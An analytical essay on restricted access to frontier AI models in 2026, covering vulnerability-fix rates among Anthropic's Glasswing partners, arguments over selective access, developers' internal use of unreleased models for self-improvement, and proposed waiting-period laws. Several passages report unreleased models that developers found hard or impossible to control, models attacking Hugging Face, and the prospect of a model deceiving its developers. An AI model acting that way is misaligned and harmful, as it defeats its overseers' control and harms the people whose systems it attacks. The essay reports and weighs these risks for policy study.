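The 530 reports include some that maintainers asked to see before anyone had checked them. Only 14% of the reported flaws had been fixed. That share was bound to rise, because many reports were recent and Anthropic gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 fixes for 1,596 reports, or 6%. It treats these reports as part of the partners' 10,000 discoveries, but Anthropic counted the two separately, so the 6% applies only to open-source projects. Anthropic gives no overall fix rate for its partners.

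Companies with an older model and their own engineers did better. Anthropic began selling a security tool to business customers that spring, and in three weeks those customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been easier or less serious, but the customers could also change their own code at once, without waiting for a volunteer to read a report. During those weeks, having people who could make repairs may have mattered more for defense than having the better model.

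Partners also learned how to direct the model, and that experience might have given them a more durable lead. But such a lead shrinks faster when the supplier shares the know-how, as Anthropic chose to do. In May it offered other qualifying security teams the instructions and software that it and its partners had developed, and Cisco published the specification for its own evaluation system.

None of this shows that partners gained commercially. Early access might have helped CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, win customers from rivals that lacked it, but neither Anthropic nor the critics of its programme offer figures on this.

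### Whether anyone left out was harmed

The critics name no firm, bank or country that suffered a break-in or lost business because it lacked one of the restricted models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that defenders stay exposed longer when they have to wait for the best tools. That is plausible, but the institute has not measured any such harm.

The harm could exist without being visible, because a company that suffers a break-in often can't tell whether a better scan would have prevented it, and few companies publicise their losses. Many outsiders also benefited. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including the customers and competitors of the organisations in Glasswing. An excluded bank got that protection for its browsers and operating systems, but not for the payment software it wrote itself.

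Some smaller losses are easier to estimate. If GPT-5.6 Terra did the same work as GPT-5.5 for half the price, a firm spending $100,000 a month on GPT-5.5 missed about $11,500 in savings for each week it had to wait. Customers who had moved work to Fable 5 in its first three days had to move it back for 19 days. These were nuisances for most firms, but a start-up that had built a product on Fable could have had much of its launch disrupted.

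A better test would compare the first 50 or so Glasswing partners with the 150 that joined at least eight weeks later. If the head start mattered, the later group should have had more break-ins, or more serious flaws left in its software, during the spring and summer. Anthropic chose the first partners because their software was especially important, so the comparison would need to match the two groups carefully. Nobody appears to have published this comparison.

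### The dispute over selective access

The case for restriction depends on how long repairs take. Attackers can use a flaw until defenders find it, write a patch and get users to install it. Publishing the patch can also help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. In one Anthropic test, reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos took 31 minutes to turn a published Windows flaw into a working attack. If defenders and attackers had received the model on the same day, attackers could have used it against thousands of unrepaired flaws.

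A head start helps only if it gives maintainers enough time to fix flaws. In early June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 showed similar skills by September, sooner than that forecast implied. For a flaw reported on 22 May, the 90-day period ended on 20 August, so a prompt maintainer would have fixed it in time. But Anthropic had another 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported that day, and their maintainers would have less time.

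R Street argues the opposite, using a bank as its example. If the bank and an attacker have the same AI, the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix a flaw permanently. Wide access should therefore favour defenders. This holds for software that the bank wrote and can change quickly, but banks also run other companies' software and have to wait for their patches. The open-source figures show that these waits can be long. They also partly support R Street, because each additional company with access brings its own engineers to make repairs.

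R Street also argues that attackers already have capable models. It cites the security start-up Aisle, which found that all eight models it tried, some of them small and cheap, could detect one of the best-known flaws Mythos had discovered. But Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that Aisle had given the models the pieces of code that contained the flaws. Finding those pieces among millions of lines is harder. An attacker could split a large program into pieces and have a small model check each one, but would then have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

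The charge that selection favours large firms is better supported. Most of the named launch partners are very large American companies, and some, such as Cisco and CrowdStrike, also worked with OpenAI's programme. Anthropic's criterion makes large partners nearly inevitable, since an attack that could affect 100 million people usually has to go through a large supplier. Choosing these suppliers is a sensible way to protect the most people, but it also gives them a tool that their smaller competitors lack. OpenAI widened access a little by working with SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike that was not among Anthropic's named launch partners.

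The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos but opposes lasting restriction. It argues that open models will catch up, so the time and money should go into making systems harder to attack. The administration had instead proposed cutting the federal cybersecurity agency's budget by $700 million for 2027. The think tank also expects foreign countries to turn to Chinese AI if Washington can cut them off from American models. The June withdrawal made the risk of being cut off concrete, and the first customers to regain access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 were all American organisations.

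Restriction can also fail if people gain access without permission. Anthropic investigated possible unauthorised access to Mythos in the spring. Two hundred organisations may have tens of thousands of employees, any of whom could expose a password.

### Whether limited access will become normal

In *Cut Off*, written before Fable 5 came out, the policy writer Anton Leicht expected restricted access to become the usual way of releasing frontier models. He gives three causes that reinforce one another. Developers will hold back dangerous capabilities. They will also restrict access to prevent distillation, because they can't recover their research costs if a competitor copies each model within six months. Finally, once the US government controls access for security reasons, it may use that control as leverage in trade disputes and other negotiations.

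Leicht's third cause is scarce computing power. A software company can sell one more licence at almost no cost, but each additional user of a frontier model takes up chips that could serve someone else. A developer with more demand than chips has less reason to take on a new customer, especially a foreign one with extra legal requirements. Falling prices don't solve this for anyone who always needs the best model. Leicht expects each model to go first to US security agencies, then to trusted defenders, then to firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it through limited products, with unrestricted use only once its successor had entered the same process.

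His main remedies are better defences, more data centres, and bargains between governments and AI companies. An American ally could offer cheap electricity to a data centre on its territory in return for a contract guaranteeing access to frontier AI. If the company broke the contract, the ally could cut off the power. If the US government ordered the company to break it, the company would have a financial reason to lobby against the order.

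Events since then support parts of this forecast. Developers vet customers for the riskiest capabilities, and the US government has intervened more forcefully than most people expected. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards against distillation switched users to a weaker model without telling them. Anthropic made the switch visible after protests. OpenAI planned to offer an especially fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited number of customers at first because it lacked the capacity to serve more.

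The compute argument has held up less well. Leicht wrote that a second Mythos would not be cheaper than the first. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Mythos 5, two months after Mythos Preview, cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That is 60% less than Mythos Preview cost. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40. A task may use more tokens than before, and Anthropic may have set the first price high to discourage use, but one would not expect prices to fall like this if chips were becoming too scarce to sell.

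Developers also need the revenue from wide sales. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Divided among 200 partners, that would be about $50 million each. Selective access can bring in some money, but a company with costs that high has to sell its best general abilities to millions of people. Anthropic and OpenAI do this while withholding a few dangerous skills, an approach Leicht didn't anticipate in forecasting restricted general access.

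Competition limits how far one company can restrict access to a model by itself. Mythos Preview lost much of its exclusivity when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and a developer that held back a model for too long would lose customers to its rival. But competition doesn't help outsiders if the government restricts both companies at once, as it briefly did in the last week of June. They would then have to wait for an open-weight or foreign model, and in cybersecurity that wait has recently been four to seven months.

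## AI developers' early use of their own unreleased models

An AI developer can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, then use the successor to help build the model after that. People in the industry call this recursive self-improvement. The term covers everything from an AI that cleans up training data to one that designs and trains its successor without human help. Early use of AI is more likely to compound for AI developers than for anyone else, because their product is the next model. A bank that gets a model early can use it to repair its payment software, but this won't bring the bank the next model any sooner.

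The advantage compounds only if the unreleased model is clearly better than what rivals have and speeds up research as a whole, not just coding.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than the ones they sell. The report relies on more than two dozen anonymous sources, some of whom want their companies to slow down, but public results support their account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. On 8 September, days after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and credited a next-generation model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Liberty (2026) argues in *Living One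 Model Ahead* that competitors may therefore get one generation of models when the developer is already using the next.

These results don't show how many months ahead the internal models are, because a famous proof may depend as much on the amount of computing as on the model. OpenAI, for example, had about 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes at once.

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after training it, but GPT-4 could do little to help train its successor. Newer models can do much more of that work, so a delay of the same length now benefits the developer more.

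### What the developers report

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, made the most direct claim about early use. In a post on 5 September, which Liberty reproduces, he called Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He wrote that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI would ship some products about six months early, at its next developer conference instead of in mid-2027.

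If that happens, OpenAI will have six more months to win customers with those products, even though its competitors can now use Astra too. But Sottiaux didn't say which plans had moved or how many hadn't, and he was talking about a model that had just gone on sale. He was also describing products, which are weaker evidence of compounding than research on the next model would be.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at customers' prices, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher, respectively. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the chips, but it gives up whatever it could have earned by selling that capacity.

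Agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. In May, their total was still lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 hours of agent time per human day and notes that it includes agents started by other agents. The figure measures running time rather than results, so an agent that monitors a training run overnight adds hours to the total. Such monitoring is one of the uses that grew notably.

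According to OpenAI's other figures, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had far more compute than in 2025, which would allow more experiments even without better agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these measures suggest.

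AI can also help developers get more work from the same compute. OpenAI's models helped design its Jalapeño chip, and Codex with Astra then wrote programs for it. On selected parts of a language model, those programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those written by human experts, according to Liberty. Every later experiment that uses such a program needs less computing time, so these gains can accumulate.

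Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

A simple formula shows why 26% need not mean a large speed-up. If AI did a share f of the work in no time at all and the rest went on at its old pace, research would speed up by a factor of

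1 ÷ (1 − f).

For the 26% of work that Claude leads, the formula gives a factor of 1.35. Claude also helps with other work, so the true figure could be higher. The factor rises steeply as the share approaches 100%, from 2 at 50% to 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. If AI can take over the last few tasks, a developer could therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones within months.

Anthropic's other figures are smaller the closer they come to measuring research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in June the company cited an eightfold rise in code per engineer, while the median estimate among 130 staff was four times their former output. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI but did not believe it was going twice as fast. Choosing what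 to try next may be one of the remaining bottlenecks. In one internal experiment at difficult points in real research, Claude's choice of the next step held up against the human researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Google's two accounts

In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

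Within seven weeks of that report, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) defines the term broadly, as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. The October report measured progress, while Kavukcuoglu described AI's contribution to it without quantifying that contribution. AI could contribute a great deal while progress stayed steady, if further improvements had become harder to find. More frequent releases also needn't mean faster progress, since a company can release the same improvements in smaller steps. It may also have been too early for Google's index to show a change. METR (2026) points out that capability trends are a lagging measure,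 because AI's help in summer shows up only in later models.

METR also warns that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes. Developers have little reason to publicise failures, such as agents wasting compute. Controlled experiments would provide better evidence, but they have become difficult to run. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its trial of programmers working with and without AI, more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. Those who did take part were probably the ones AI helped least, so METR expected its estimate of AI's benefit to be too low.

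Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, using language models to estimate how long each contribution would take an experienced engineer without AI. By this measure, contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. These estimates are an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

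The self-reports are therefore good evidence that developers use their own models heavily and that this use is growing fast, but weak evidence of how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. Anthropic's "not twice as fast" and Google's October report deserve somewhat more trust than the larger numbers, since a company that wants to impress investors would not choose them, though one that wants to avoid regulation might.

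### When three months become expensive

If AI makes a developer's research less than twice as fast, an outsider who gets the same model three months later loses fairly little. But the outsider loses more from the same delay once progress accelerates. Nardo's figures from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model illustrate this, and the table adds a later date and a six-month delay to those figures. Speeds are multiples of the speed of software research without AI.

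| Date in the model | Best internal model | Model 3 months older | Ratio | Model 6 months older | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 9 | 3.3 | 25 |
| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 20 | 9 | 189 |

In June 2028, a month's work with the best model achieves as much as 2.8 months at normal speed, and a month's work with a three-month-old model achieves as much as two. In May 2029, the figures are about 142 years for the best model and seven years for the three-month-old one.

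The ratio rises because each model in the forecast speeds up work on the next, so quarterly growth increases from 1.4-fold to 20-fold.

The growing ratio doesn't mean that a rival developer falls further behind in time. Suppose the rival has the same resources, builds its own models and follows the same curve three months later. It reaches a speed of 84 in May 2029 and 1,700 in August, so its lag is still three months. In general, if a developer's rate of progress depends only on how good its own model S already is,

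dS/dt = f(S),

then a follower passes through the same stages at a fixed interval, however steep the curve. For the lag to lengthen, the leader needs some further advantage, such as more chips or methods that it keeps secret. If the follower can copy some of the leader's work, the lag gets shorter.

But a constant lag would do little to protect the follower if the leader could do a century of research in a month. The leader might use that month to secure patents or customers, or to make discoveries that nobody else could match in time.

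These figures come from a model, not from measurements. Nobody has observed a speed-up near 84-fold, and experiments still take computing time however fast an AI can propose them. Nardo marked the June 2028 figures for older models as guesses.

The dates are also outdated. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply. All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Anthropic's August account also fits an earlier date, because research that is "significantly faster" but not twice as fast could already match the speedup of 1.5 that Nardo's table implies for December 2027. But the AI Futures Project's main evidence for shortening its forecasts was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one developer's research,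 so the new forecast has the same weaknesses as the evidence from inside these companies.

### Whether developers will stop selling their best models

Customers may get each model a few months late, but they still get it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects that to change. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that the drawbacks of selling the best model will grow for a leading developer while the benefits shrink.

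Releasing a model takes staff and compute away from building the next one. The company has to build classifiers and interfaces, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for jobs that customers care about but that don't help AI research, such as designing slides. The faster research moves, the more progress the company loses with each week of delay. Patel also expects public anger once AI can do whole office jobs. A release that visibly threatens another group of workers could provoke the government, while internal work might not. And a company that believes it can reach superintelligence first will expect to earn far more from that than from selling today's models.

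Mills reports that staff at both companies are already debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. One option is to let customers benefit only through finished products, for example in business software or science. The developer would then compete with firms that can't rent the model it uses.

AI companies need revenue, so they can't easily keep their best models off the market. A reader of Nardo's post raised this objection, asking how the companies could keep growing exponentially without releasing better models. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in less than a quarter after a slow start to the year, helped by the launch of GPT-5.6, according to a *Financial Times* story quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Google DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, said in August that AI revenue couldn't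 yet support the industry's spending, according to a Chinese news report by Bao, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*.

Nardo replied that developers could keep growing for a while by selling existing models to more people, and could show unreleased ones to investors in private. They could also train older models further to make them cheaper and better. Anthropic's experience lends this some support. The company was struggling to attract users to its best model that summer, but its annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Sekhon also called recursive self-improvement the central investment case for the industry's spending, and investors who believe that may pay for a model that never goes on sale. The revenue objection is therefore strong for the next model or two and weaker after that.

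**Rivals are close behind.** GPT-5.5 limited how long Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview exclusive, and a rival could do the same to any developer that held back its best model. But this depends on at least one close rival choosing to sell, and every leading developer faces the incentives that Patel describes. If none did, open-weight developers would still limit how far the public could fall behind, though they could no longer train on outputs from the leaders' newest models.

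**Some models may be unsafe to release.** Mills's sources describe internal models that their developers have found difficult or impossible to control in tests. Patel answers that a developer who doesn't trust a model with the public should trust it even less to build its successor. A hidden flaw could pass into the next model, which would be more capable and harder to check. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) states this as a rule that developers should take the lower-stakes risk first.

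Patel claims that the problems a developer must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before self-improvement. This is convincing for a model that deceives its developers, but less convincing for one that obeys whoever is using it. Millions of strangers can use a public model, and some will rephrase a request for a weapon until one version works. A few thousand vetted employees pose much less of that risk, so a model could be acceptable for internal use but dangerous to release.

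Internal use is itself risky. Unreleased models attacked the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Two proposals for a waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with a speed limit on self-improvement. Under the limit, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could later make the wait much longer.

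Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Both figures come from Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

Patel supports the waiting period but would require the developer to offer the model to the public throughout. No model could help build its successor until customers had been able to use it for at least 90 days. The public version could have safeguards, and it could refuse to do frontier AI research so that foreign competitors couldn't use it for that purpose.

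The two rules would have led to very different dates in 2026. If Amodei's wait had started on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have started using the model to improve its successors sometime between 6 June and 6 July. Under Patel's rule, the wait would have depended on Fable 5, the public version, which was on sale without interruption only from 1 July. Ninety days from then is 29 September, almost six months after the announcement.

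Amodei's rule would slow the compounding but let a developer keep its best model to itself indefinitely. Patel's rule would give law firms and drug companies access to each model before the developer could use it to build a better one. It would help rival developers less, because the public version might refuse to assist with their research. It would also give the government more power than Patel discusses, because an order blocking a model's release would also block its use in research.

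Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, used the group's model to estimate the effect of the waiting periods. A 60-to-90-day wait on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The single six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay. All these estimates are very uncertain, and they come from the group whose model produced Nardo's table.

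A real law would probably achieve less, because Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could make many small improvements and argue that none was significant, or it could redirect its compute to other models. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on Astra to high-security research environments. In the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. By those figures, the total fell by only about 2%.

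How much a delay hurts the leader also depends on whether its rivals have to wait too. In early December, the best closed model on sale was about three months ahead of the best open-weight one, so a law that delayed only American developers, and not Chinese ones, by two months could use up most of that lead. The true lead may be longer if unreleased models are counted. Lifland still wants a longer delay and thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years, far longer than the American lead.
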